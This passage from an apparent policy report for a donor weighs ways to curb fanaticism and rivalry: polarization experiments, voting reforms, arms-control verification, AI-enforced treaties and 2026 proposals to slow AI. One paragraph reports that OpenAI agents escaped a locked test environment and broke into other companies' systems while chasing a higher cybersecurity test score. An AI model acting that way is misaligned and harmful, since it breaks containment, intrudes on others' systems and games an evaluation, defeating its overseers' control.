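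Willingness to hurt an opponent for no gain may be closer to what causes agential suffering risks. Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) measured it with a "nastiness game" in *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*. The first player can keep $2.50 or pass it to the second player, who then decides whether the first gets $3.75 or nothing. The second player keeps the $2.50 either way, so the main reason to leave the first with nothing is to hurt them.

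Only 8 percent of participants left a supporter of their own party with nothing, but 34 percent left an opponent with nothing. Many didn't feel guilty about it. When asked on a seven-point scale what they *should* do, those who gave nothing most often chose the answer most strongly in favor of giving nothing.

The researchers then showed the brewery's advertisement to about half of another 1,002 people. Of those who saw it, 21.9 percent left an opponent with nothing, compared with 28.5 percent of those who hadn't seen it. The video seems to have reduced spite as well as dislike, which is encouraging. But it didn't significantly increase trust in opponents, and the researchers couldn't show that it narrowed the gap between how people treated opponents and allies. They also measured the effect immediately, with only a few dollars at stake.

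None of these experiments measured fanaticism itself. Voelkel and colleagues asked about hostility and violence separately, but the population averages are weak evidence about the few people who are extreme in every respect. Average support for violence was already low, so a small reduction could have come entirely from people who would never have hurt anyone. Committed fanatics are also unlikely to sign up for online surveys about politics.

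Research on conspiracy theories comes closer to testing whether dogmatic people can change their minds. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a combined analysis of debunking experiments. Checking facts directly and offering other explanations both reduced conspiracy beliefs, but only modestly. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) cites research in which GPT-4 reduced such beliefs even among strong believers, partly because it had enough information about each theory to respond in detail.

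This might not work on people who don't think evidence should settle the question. Althaus and colleagues cite surveys in which about 30 percent of Americans said they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. More than half of people in Iran and more than 90 percent in Pakistan agreed that religion is always right in such conflicts and that theirs is the only acceptable one. Most of these people aren't fanatics, but campaigns tested on Democrats and Republicans may not work in countries where dogmatic certainty is much more common. The jihadists in Spanish prisons also kept their attachments for years.

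Not everyone in a fanatical movement is a true believer, which gives some reason for hope. Althaus and colleagues note that some followers are opportunists, some give in to group pressure, and many are ordinary people looking for meaning. These people might leave if they had a better alternative, but none of the experiments described here offered them one.

### From voters to leaders

Even a lasting change in attitudes would matter only if it affected who governs and how. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America* describes scholars as divided on this. Some expect hostility between parties to have dire consequences for democracy, while others doubt that it weakens support for democratic norms at all.

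The best evidence for a connection comes from the megastudy's results on voting, where treatments that reduced dislike also tended to reduce people's willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own party (correlation 0.56). This makes sense, because voting against such a candidate helps the other side win, which is easier to accept if the other side seems tolerable. But only the four treatments that reduced dislike most also significantly reduced support for undemocratic candidates. The candidates were hypothetical, so the results can't show that any real election would have turned out differently.

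Voters often forgive undemocratic behavior by their own side. Nearly 300 candidates who denied or questioned the 2020 presidential result won Republican nominations in 2022, and more than 170 of them were elected. In the megastudy's comparison group, willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates averaged 52.5, twice the average support for the undemocratic practices themselves. Many people seem to know their candidate's behavior is wrong but care more about winning.

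Polarization may also spread mainly from leaders to voters, in which case campaigns aimed at voters would not address its main cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes polarization as a political strategy as well as a social phenomenon, and politicians who win by stirring up hostility have little reason to stop. Westwood, who co-wrote *Why Depolarization is Hard*, told Dartmouth that efforts to change individuals will keep failing as long as politicians gain votes and the media gain viewers from outrage.

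*The Structural Turn in Polarization Research* gives another reason to expect individual efforts to fail. In its mathematical model, economic stress produces polarization, which persists after the economy recovers. Anyone who becomes conciliatory while others stay hostile does badly, so no one wants to go first. If the model is right, preventing polarization would be far easier than reversing it, and a reform large enough to change most people's behavior at once might last even if many small efforts wouldn't. This is only a model, but it is consistent with how quickly the experimental effects faded.

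A brief change in attitudes could still have lasting results if it came just before an important vote. Voelkel and colleagues found that several treatments increased support for reforms such as automatic voter registration, so a campaign in the week before a referendum might help pass a law that stays in force long after voters forget the campaign. However, opponents of reform can campaign that week too, and the treatment that most increased support for reform, the video about democratic collapse, also increased support for violence.

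### Voting rules

Changing institutions might work better than persuasion because it can change what politicians gain from hostility. Althaus and colleagues draw on the political scientist Lee Drutman, who blames much of America's polarization on a voting system that leaves only two serious parties. He favors proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, and fusion voting, which lets several parties nominate the same candidate. Under fusion voting, a moderate party could endorse the less extreme major-party candidate, and its supporters could vote for that candidate without joining either major party.

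Proportional representation might limit the power of fanatics. Suppose two parties each have half the voters, and a fanatical faction makes up 26 percent of all voters, all in the same party. The faction is a narrow majority of that party, so it can choose the party's candidate. If the party's other supporters stay loyal, the faction has an even chance of winning the presidency. With proportional representation and a government chosen by parliament, it would get 26 percent of the seats and need partners to form a majority, which it will struggle to find if it has called everyone else evil.

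The same system can help a much smaller group. If two moderate blocs win 48 and 47 percent of the seats and fanatics win 5 percent, either bloc can govern with the fanatics' support. The moderates could govern together instead, but they may dislike each other too much. Under winner-take-all rules, a party with 5 percent of the vote spread evenly across the country would probably win nothing. This drawback matters for suffering risks because even a small share of power could let fanatics do great harm.

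The historical evidence is also mixed. Weimar Germany had proportional representation, and Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 at the head of a coalition with conservatives. Yet the Nazis had been the largest party in July 1932 with 37 percent of the vote, so a winner-take-all system might have brought them to power sooner. In Hungary in 2010, the Fidesz party won about 53 percent of the vote but more than two-thirds of the seats, partly because many seats went to district winners. It then used that majority to write a new constitution, for which it would have needed allies under strict proportionality.

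Other reformers favor ranked ballots, open primaries, or approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Researchers can't assign voting systems to countries at random, so the case for all these reforms depends on comparisons and theory. The systematic review *What to do about polarization* found a large gap across the field between what scholars recommend and what they have evidence for.

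Such reforms are also hard to pass, because the legislators who would have to vote for a new system mostly owe their seats to the old one. A donor could fund a national campaign for decades and achieve nothing, although a change in one state or city might be more feasible.

### Courts, elections and schools

Protecting courts and elections may matter more than changing how people vote, because it limits the damage from one bad election. Suppose a fanatical party has a 20 percent chance of winning each election. If one victory is enough to abolish democracy, the chance that this happens within ten elections is 89 percent. If the party must win twice in a row because independent judges can hold it off for one term, the chance falls to 27 percent. If it must win three in a row, the chance is about 5 percent.

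Moderating voters does less in this example. Halving the party's chance in each election to 10 percent, without protecting the courts, would still leave a 65 percent chance of disaster over ten elections. The numbers are made up, and a party that has won once can often tilt the next election in its favor. But the example shows how a safeguard can reduce risk more than a large improvement in public opinion can when a single failure would be permanent.

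Safeguards still need people to defend them, because courts and constitutions can't stop a leader whom soldiers and officials are willing to obey. Public opinion may therefore matter most in the few weeks when someone tries to break the rules. A politician who wants to ignore the next defeat has many potential supporters. In polls cited by Voelkel and colleagues, 42 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans thought the last presidential election their party had lost was illegitimate.

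Althaus and colleagues consider American democracy especially important because the United States leads in AI. They also want to prevent democratic decline in Europe and India. They are more cautious about trying to reform illiberal countries from outside, since American efforts have often made things worse.

Schools offer a slower way to change attitudes. Westwood wants American schools to teach people how to disagree respectfully, and Voelkel and colleagues suggest civic education as one way to deliver their more successful treatments. Children spend years in school, so schooling might succeed even though a few booster treatments failed. But none of these experiments followed students into adulthood. Whoever controls the government also usually controls the curriculum, and fanatical regimes have used schools very effectively. Strong civic education would therefore help the donor's side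 only while that side was in power.

### What could survive competition

The donor wants changes that last without further grants. Friendly feelings toward opponents seem to need constant renewal, at least when they come from a video or a conversation. A rule can last longer because people have reasons to follow it even if they never think about its purpose. In the odds formula, a successful persuasion campaign lowers the fanatics' starting share once, while a good rule could lower the rate at which people become fanatics, or fanaticism's competitive advantage, for as long as it stayed in force.

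Some rules create groups with an interest in defending them. Small parties that enter parliament through proportional representation, for example, will fight any attempt to abolish it. The European Union has made democratic reforms a condition of membership, which has given governments that want to join an economic reason to carry out reforms they might otherwise have resisted. This incentive weakens once a country has joined.

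Rules can also help a country against its rivals. If courts can make a government repay its debts, lenders will charge it less interest, and it can raise more money in a war. Tolerant countries also correct mistakes sooner and attract talented people. Althaus and colleagues suggest admitting more skilled immigrants, since they strengthen the country they join and weaken the one they leave. Competition could spread institutions like these even if nobody valued them for their own sake.

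Nobody has tested this argument over the periods that matter for suffering risks. Modern liberal institutions have lasted a few centuries at most, during which governments needed educated workers, willing soldiers and taxpayers. If AI did most of the work and fighting, a government could mistreat its people without becoming poorer or weaker, and these institutions might no longer give it a competitive advantage. They would then survive only if people valued them or if someone had made them permanent while they were still useful, perhaps by having AI systems enforce a constitution.

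A rule that survives because it makes a country rich and powerful also won't necessarily help animals or artificial minds, who can't vote, lend money or emigrate. Each generation might still have to renew compassion for them.

Althaus and colleagues therefore seem right that no political measure stands out. The persuasion campaigns are feasible, but their effects fade. Institutional reforms could last but are hard to pass, and neither approach is neglected. They add that so much money already goes into politics that spending it even slightly more effectively could be valuable. So a donor might do better to fund a five-year follow-up of the most promising programs than to run another campaign. The follow-up could measure support for violence and spite as well as dislike.

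Rivalry between countries could undo even well-designed reforms. Courts, elections and open debate take time, and leaders who fear falling behind an enemy may decide the delay is too dangerous. Althaus and colleagues warn that a war with China could lead some Americans to favor martial law and suspending democratic processes. Such an emergency might destroy institutions that have lasted through decades of domestic politics, so the donor's work at home depends partly on how intensely countries compete.

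## Agreements between rivals to limit competition

Countries can compete less intensely without becoming friendlier if they agree to give up some ways of getting ahead. In the odds formula, such an agreement lowers s, the competitive advantage of people who will sacrifice other values for power, but doesn't change anyone's starting share.

Suppose that powers willing to use pain to make artificial minds work gain 5 percent per generation on powers that refuse. If the cruel powers start with 10 percent of all resources, they hold 94 percent after 100 generations. If everyone agrees to a penalty that cancels this advantage, the cruel powers stay at 10 percent. They would still reach 58 percent if the penalty canceled only half of the advantage, or canceled all of it for only 50 generations. A weak or short-lived agreement may therefore achieve much less than the donor hopes.

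### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a race can leave every competitor worse off. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

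Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Consider the case of two teams where µ and e both equal 1 and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. But it also runs an extra 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. Both teams therefore gain by cutting safety, and they keep cutting. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less because it more often ends in disaster. At a safety level of 0.5, a further cut gains exactly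 as much as it loses, so both teams stop there, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

With n teams, safety settles at µ/(e × n), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capabilities and for teams that know everyone's. The chances of disaster when µ equals 1 are as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
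|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always lowers the chance of disaster, so the donor has a reason to moderate hatred between rivals even if the race goes on. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but fanatics may well have enmities that high. Extending the first formula to two teams with an enmity of 2 gives a 75 percent chance of disaster.

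An agreement could raise safety directly. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 both keep a promise of full safety, each can expect a value of 0.5, twice what it gets from racing. But if one team keeps its promise, the other does best by secretly cutting its safety to about 0.82. The cheating team then wins two-thirds of the time and can expect 0.54, while the honest team's expected value falls to 0.33. Neither team has a good reason to comply unless each can catch the other cheating in time to respond.

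Catching cheats also creates a problem, because inspectors who check a team's precautions will probably learn how capable it is. In the model, if two teams with an enmity of 0.5 open their laboratories to each other and the agreement then collapses, their risk of disaster rises from zero to 42 percent.

The model has a single race with a single winner, which is more like a takeover than a long competition among many powers. The disaster it describes could be human extinction, which is not the same as a suffering risk. But the arithmetic also works if "safety" stands for the share of the winner's other values that it keeps. Two bitter rivals would then each give up half of what they cared about without improving their chance of winning.

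### Why rivals fail to strike a bargain

The world spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 percent of its output, on its armed forces in 2016, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Rivals who agreed to arm less could keep the same balance of power and save much of the money, so it is puzzling that they rarely do. War is puzzling for the same reason, since rivals could both do better by agreeing than by fighting. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard account of the puzzle of war in 1995.

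Suppose two powers dispute territory worth 100. Each would win a war half the time, and each would suffer losses of 10 from the fighting. Each can expect 40 from a war, so both should accept any division that gives each side at least 40. Fearon gives three reasons why they might fight anyway. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to exaggerate. A side that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later. And some things may be impossible to divide, although Fearon thought this mattered less, since one side can usually compensate the other in another way.

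Fanaticism makes all of this worse, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists sacred values, irrational overconfidence and differences in how believable commitments are as reasons. Overconfidence alone can prevent an agreement. If a fanatic believes God or history gives him a 75 percent chance of victory, he will insist on at least 65 of the 100 while his rival still wants 40, so no division satisfies both. Sacred values have a similar effect, because someone who regards every acre as holy won't accept 60 percent of the land, or money for the rest.

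People believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises, which makes it hard for him to commit to an agreement. If he considers his enemies evil and any means acceptable, he has little reason to keep his word to them once breaking it would benefit him. In September 1938, Hitler promised that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, but his troops occupied Prague less than six months later.

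Some fanatics even welcome a fight. If war were worth 10 to one side instead of being a loss of 10, that side would demand at least 60, and only one division would be acceptable to both sides. If it enjoyed war any more, no division would be acceptable to both.

Some skeptics think the problem extends well beyond fanatics. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, while the United States wants to preserve it. The Cold War is a strong counterexample, since the superpowers had opposed aims throughout and still signed treaties that limited their missiles. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* looks beyond that rivalry and also concludes that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calm ones. But rivals have to want some deal, and Perry World House's *Obstacles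 to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* suggests that today's rivals don't. It also points to a trade-off, identified by the strategist Thomas Schelling, between the benefits both sides would share and each side's wish for the best possible terms.

### What inspectors reveal

According to Coe and Vaynman, arms control is rare because the inspectors who check compliance also see things that would be useful in a war. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why it is rare, since a state can always prove its honesty by allowing good enough inspections.

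Coe and Vaynman build a model in which one state might secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out a small discount for the future, the first state will keep its word if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × V ≥ λG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and has a probability λ of succeeding in each period, and success brings a gain of G compared with being caught. The left side is what a state risks by cheating. V is the value that the deal creates for both states together, which the watching state can offer as a reward and then withdraw. The watching state discovers the cheating if the new weapons appear, or with probability τ if the effort is still under way.

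Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 100, k is 1 and V is 20. The temptation is then 9, and a detection rate of 39 percent is enough to deter cheating. If the forbidden weapon were twice as valuable, the temptation would be 19 and the required rate would rise to 94 percent. Now suppose that inspections good enough to catch more than 60 percent of secret efforts would expose so many weaknesses that the watching state would rather attack than keep the deal. Only the first agreement could then work. If inspections exposed nothing useful, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation.

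Iraq shows how badly this can go for a state that has mostly complied. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. But the office that had hidden those programs also protected Saddam's life, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging plots against him. When he obstructed inspectors at his palaces and security offices, American officials took this as proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

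Clever design can sometimes make inspections less dangerous. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors could visit any Soviet or American missile site at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. Negotiators later settled on much narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a forbidden type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This helped produce the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

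### Battleships and biological weapons

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships. They included no inspections, yet they held back competition in these ships for more than a decade. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and reporters could see it being built. Britain's Admiralty thought inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and measuring their guns.

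The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and any country with conscription had a huge reserve of trained men. Checking the limits would have required intrusive inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had, and the United States worried that they would reveal American defenses in the Philippines to Japan. Governments therefore spent less on battleships but kept competing in other weapons. An agreement on AI could similarly shift competition to whatever the agreement didn't cover.

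The naval limits ended after political changes in Germany and Japan brought to power governments that no longer wanted them. So even an easily monitored agreement depended on who ruled the countries that signed it. For the donor, this is some evidence that moderating fanaticism and limiting competition work better together than either does alone.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspections either, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Soon after signing, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

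Coe and Vaynman's reasoning explains the difference fairly well. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon fits inside an ordinary building, can produce dangerous quantities quickly, and looks much like one that makes vaccines. Without inspections, the chance of detection was far too low to deter a government that wanted the weapons. The United States signed anyway. It had already given up its own program in 1969, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack if another country cheated.

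The Soviet Union doesn't seem to have gained much power from its cheating, and it collapsed less than 20 years after it signed. *When the world's at stake* notes that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Selection depends on how much power cheating brings. A large secret program that brings none leaves s almost unchanged, but an AI program that secretly pulled ahead could bring a great deal.

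### Can anyone inspect AI?

AI resembles both cases in some ways. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips, housed in buildings that are about as hard to hide as a shipyard. But the same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or be used to design a weapon, and nobody can tell which from outside. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma such technology creates for arms control, since states want to limit its military uses without losing its civilian ones. AI's civilian uses may be worth trillions of dollars.

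The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. Its technical governance team wants governments to build the capacity to stop AI development on demand. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the team calls this an "Off Switch" and compares it with three alternatives: an American government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation of private companies, and countries slowing each other down by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

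The team rates the American project as a high risk for war, loss of control and the lock-in of harmful values. It rates a coordinated halt as a low risk for war and loss of control, but a medium risk for lock-in. These ratings are judgments, and other experts would dispute several of them. But the lock-in rating matters to a donor worried about suffering, because whoever controls a system that can stop AI development everywhere could also use it for their own ends.

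Sabotage would limit competition without a treaty if each country could see its rivals' progress and disrupt it. The same team worries that this balance would be unstable, partly because it depends on frontier AI continuing to need so many chips. If better algorithms made a few hundred chips enough, rival projects would be much harder to find, which would also make an agreement harder to verify.

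### Treaties that AI would enforce

AI could also help rivals believe each other's promises. Forethought describes treaties in which each country would give the AI systems in its army and police the goal of upholding the treaty. Those systems would then refuse to help a leader who later wanted to break it. If this worked, it would solve Fearon's problem of a rising power that can't credibly promise to restrain itself later. Forethought expects that both sides would often want such a treaty because it would spare them the losses from war and economic conflict.

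Both countries would have to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot on each side was loyal to the treaty. One secret factory making disloyal drones could defeat the treaty. Inspectors would also need to read an AI system's goals from its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and confirm that the army was really using those weights. Forethought thinks this should be possible in principle as researchers get better at understanding what happens inside AI systems.

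Nobody can yet guarantee the loyalty of an army of AI agents, and OpenAI has failed to contain its own agents even during a test. In July 2026, the company revealed that some of them had escaped from a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

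Reading a rival's military AI would also expose almost all the information it contained, which is an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. They suggest that a neutral monitor could have full access and report only whether each side was complying. But human monitors may be biased, or one side may infiltrate them, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. Two countries might instead build an AI inspector together, let it examine everything, allow it to output only "yes" or "no", and then erase it. This is speculative, and each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden something in the inspector.

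The treaty's effect on suffering would depend heavily on what it covered. It could forbid torture and threats for as long as both powers lasted. But the parties would write the terms themselves, and two fanatical regimes might instead promise never to interfere with each other's prisoners. A treaty that froze the balance of power would also end selection between the parties, so the values each government held at the time would matter a great deal. That is a reason to moderate fanaticism before anyone signs and to make the first treaties temporary, which Forethought's proposal allows.

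### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They also wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

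The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This made the letter easier to sign, and both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic endorsed it. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count showing that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, said that openness within the United States wouldn't solve an international race, and called for international coordination that each side could verify.

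In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also pressed the developers to work together. They thought a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second may require government help, because competitors who agree to slow down can break antitrust law.

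*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 shows fairly clearly how long a company thinks it can wait if its rivals don't have to wait as well.

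Some critics object to who is making these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why the industry should police itself. A speed limit that slows every company equally would tend to preserve the leader's position. This is a good reason for someone other than the leader to write the limit, though it doesn't make the limit a bad idea. Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the July letter played down the danger of extinction, and doubted that security measures and oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence.

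Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while still restricting its access to advanced chips. These aims are in tension, because the restrictions may give China a reason to negotiate but also show its leaders that the United States intends to stay ahead.

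The US and Chinese governments have at least started talking. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and the US was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the time.

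| Proposal or agreement | Whose competition it would limit | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Companies and states, if anyone builds and uses the tools | A request to the US government |
| Evaluators inside companies | Companies, by making their promises checkable | Voluntary at Anthropic |
| Joint standards among companies in democracies | Companies | Proposed |
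| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Companies under US law | Proposed, with a 14-day version at Anthropic |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | States | Proposed |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue | Neither directly, though they could lead to limits on states | Agreed |
| Human control of military AI | States, for one use of AI | Agreed, with no public plan for checking it |

Limits on companies alone could still help. In the race model with an enmity of 1 and no information, six teams have an 83 percent chance of disaster. If five of them are American and merge, two teams remain and the chance falls to 50 percent. But if American law holds the merged team to full safety while an equally capable Chinese rival chooses its own level, the American team is like the honest team with a cheating partner and loses two-thirds of the time. The United States is ahead, so it could accept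 some delay. If its lead were nine months and each new model required a 75-day wait that China didn't match, four models would use up the lead.

Waiting two or three months would barely affect which values prevail over many generations. Supporters of these proposals mostly want time to make AI safe, and the donor should judge the proposals mainly on that. In the longer term, the proposals matter because they might produce things like experienced evaluators, methods for monitoring chips, and officials in Washington and Beijing who know whom to call. Negotiators would need all of these for a more ambitious agreement, and none existed in a usable form for most of the race so far. The work is probably also cheap compared with the AI industry's spending, which makes it a plausible use of the donor's grant.

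### Rivals who want the race

Every agreement described so far offers something to people who would rather not race. Carlsmith's locusts, who want growth for its own sake, would get nothing from such a deal, because avoiding an arms race would deprive them of something they enjoy. Their opponents couldn't shame them into restraint by setting an example either, because an agent that always grabs what it can will take more from a neighbor who holds back.

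Probably nobody today is a pure locust, but competition could gradually produce agents that resemble them, because an organization that comes to value growth for its own sake may outgrow one that still sees it as a means to something else. Ordinary rivals can weaken that pressure by limiting their own competition while such agents are still rare. They can also promise each other never to create AI systems with such values. That promise would be harder to police than a limit on battleships, since a single violator could release a system that spread by itself. Once locusts held serious power, the others would have to restrain them by force or make their attacks fail.

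## Technology that makes defense easier than attack

Good defenses can work even against rivals who would never sign or keep a treaty. A situation is *defense-dominant* when holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) builds on a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who considered how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar of attacking forces, and how much either side gains by striking first.

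Cheap defense can end an arms race without an agreement. Suppose two wary rivals own weapons that can attack or defend, and each needs 50 cents of new weapons to offset a dollar of the other's. If one spends an extra $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first adds $25 million, and so on until the race stops at about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20 instead, each response is larger than the last, and the race continues until one of them runs out of money or starts a war.

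Potential attackers also have to know that the defenses work. In 1914, machine guns and trenches gave defenders an enormous advantage, but Europe's leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and thought that whoever attacked first would win. The armies discovered the defenders' advantage only after the war had begun.

### An attacker's chance of winning

Economists who study conflict use formulas called contest success functions. In a simple one, the attacker has resources A, the defender has resources D, and each unit of defense is worth k units of attack. The attacker's chance of winning is

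A / (A + kD)

| Attacker's resources compared with the defender's | k = 1 | k = 20 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 10 times as large | 91% | 33% | 1.0% |
| 100 times as large | 99% | 83% | 9.1% |

A lower chance of winning can deter an attack. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war costs the attacker 40, win or lose. An attacker with ten times the defender's resources gains about 51 on average if k is 1, but loses about 7 if k is 20. Someone who enjoys war might still attack when k is 20, but would fail two-thirds of the time.

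Even a very small chance of defeat adds up over the periods that matter for suffering risks. If an equally strong rival attacks once a century and k is 1,000, the defender has a 63 percent chance of losing at least once in 100,000 years. Holding territory forever therefore requires either a far larger advantage or rivals who stop attacking.

Strong defense slows selection by conquest but not other kinds of selection. Suppose people with power-maximizing values gain 5 percent per generation through conquest and 2 percent through faster economic growth. If they start with 10 percent of all power, they have 99 percent after 100 generations. Without conquest, they still reach 45 percent. Preventing conquest could reduce the final share by a larger factor for fanatics who fight well but run their economies badly. If they start with the same 10 percent, gain 5 percent per generation through conquest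 and lose 3 percent through slow growth, they also reach 45 percent, but without conquest they fall to about 0.6 percent.

Growth can eventually overcome a defensive advantage too. When k is 20, an attacker 20 times as large as the defender has an even chance of winning. A rival that starts out equal and gains 5 percent per generation will be that large after about 60 generations, or about five years if AI systems designed their successors every month.

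If two powers grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the larger power's relative lead widens. For example, if each power's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size and one starts out twice as large as the other, then by the time the smaller one has grown by two-thirds, the larger one has grown fivefold and is six times its rival's size. If self-improving AI causes growth like this, a defensive advantage might not last long.

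A partial shift toward defense could do harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when the balance is in the middle, because deterrence then takes a lot of weapons and the wars that still happen are large. When attacking is very easy, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. The model concerns the welfare of states, so it doesn't show which balance would be worst for prisoners or animals.

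### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a model of an invasion to show why doubling both sides' resources often matters, even though it changes nothing in the simple formula.

In a simplified example, a border has ten places where an army could break through, each with room for 1,000 soldiers per side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, and each defender the attackers meet stops two of them. If both armies have 1,000 soldiers, the defender puts 100 at each place, the attacker sends everyone to one of them, and 800 get through. With 3,000 on each side, the attacker can fill three places, each held by 300 defenders, and 1,200 get through. With 5,000 on each side, nobody gets through.

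As both sides' armies grow, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later, because a border has a limited number of places to attack. Before World War II, France fortified its border with Germany but not with Belgium, partly to save money, and the Germans exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that France would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

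Missile defense probably doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. About 4 percent of the missiles get through. If all of those hit, the ship takes an average of 0.4 hits from 10 missiles and 40 hits from 1,000. The ship can't solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in a row, but nobody has yet fought a battle between large swarms. If defense against nuclear missiles scales the way ship defense does, growing arsenals would make cities less safe even if spending on defense kept pace.

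### Finding software flaws and fixing them

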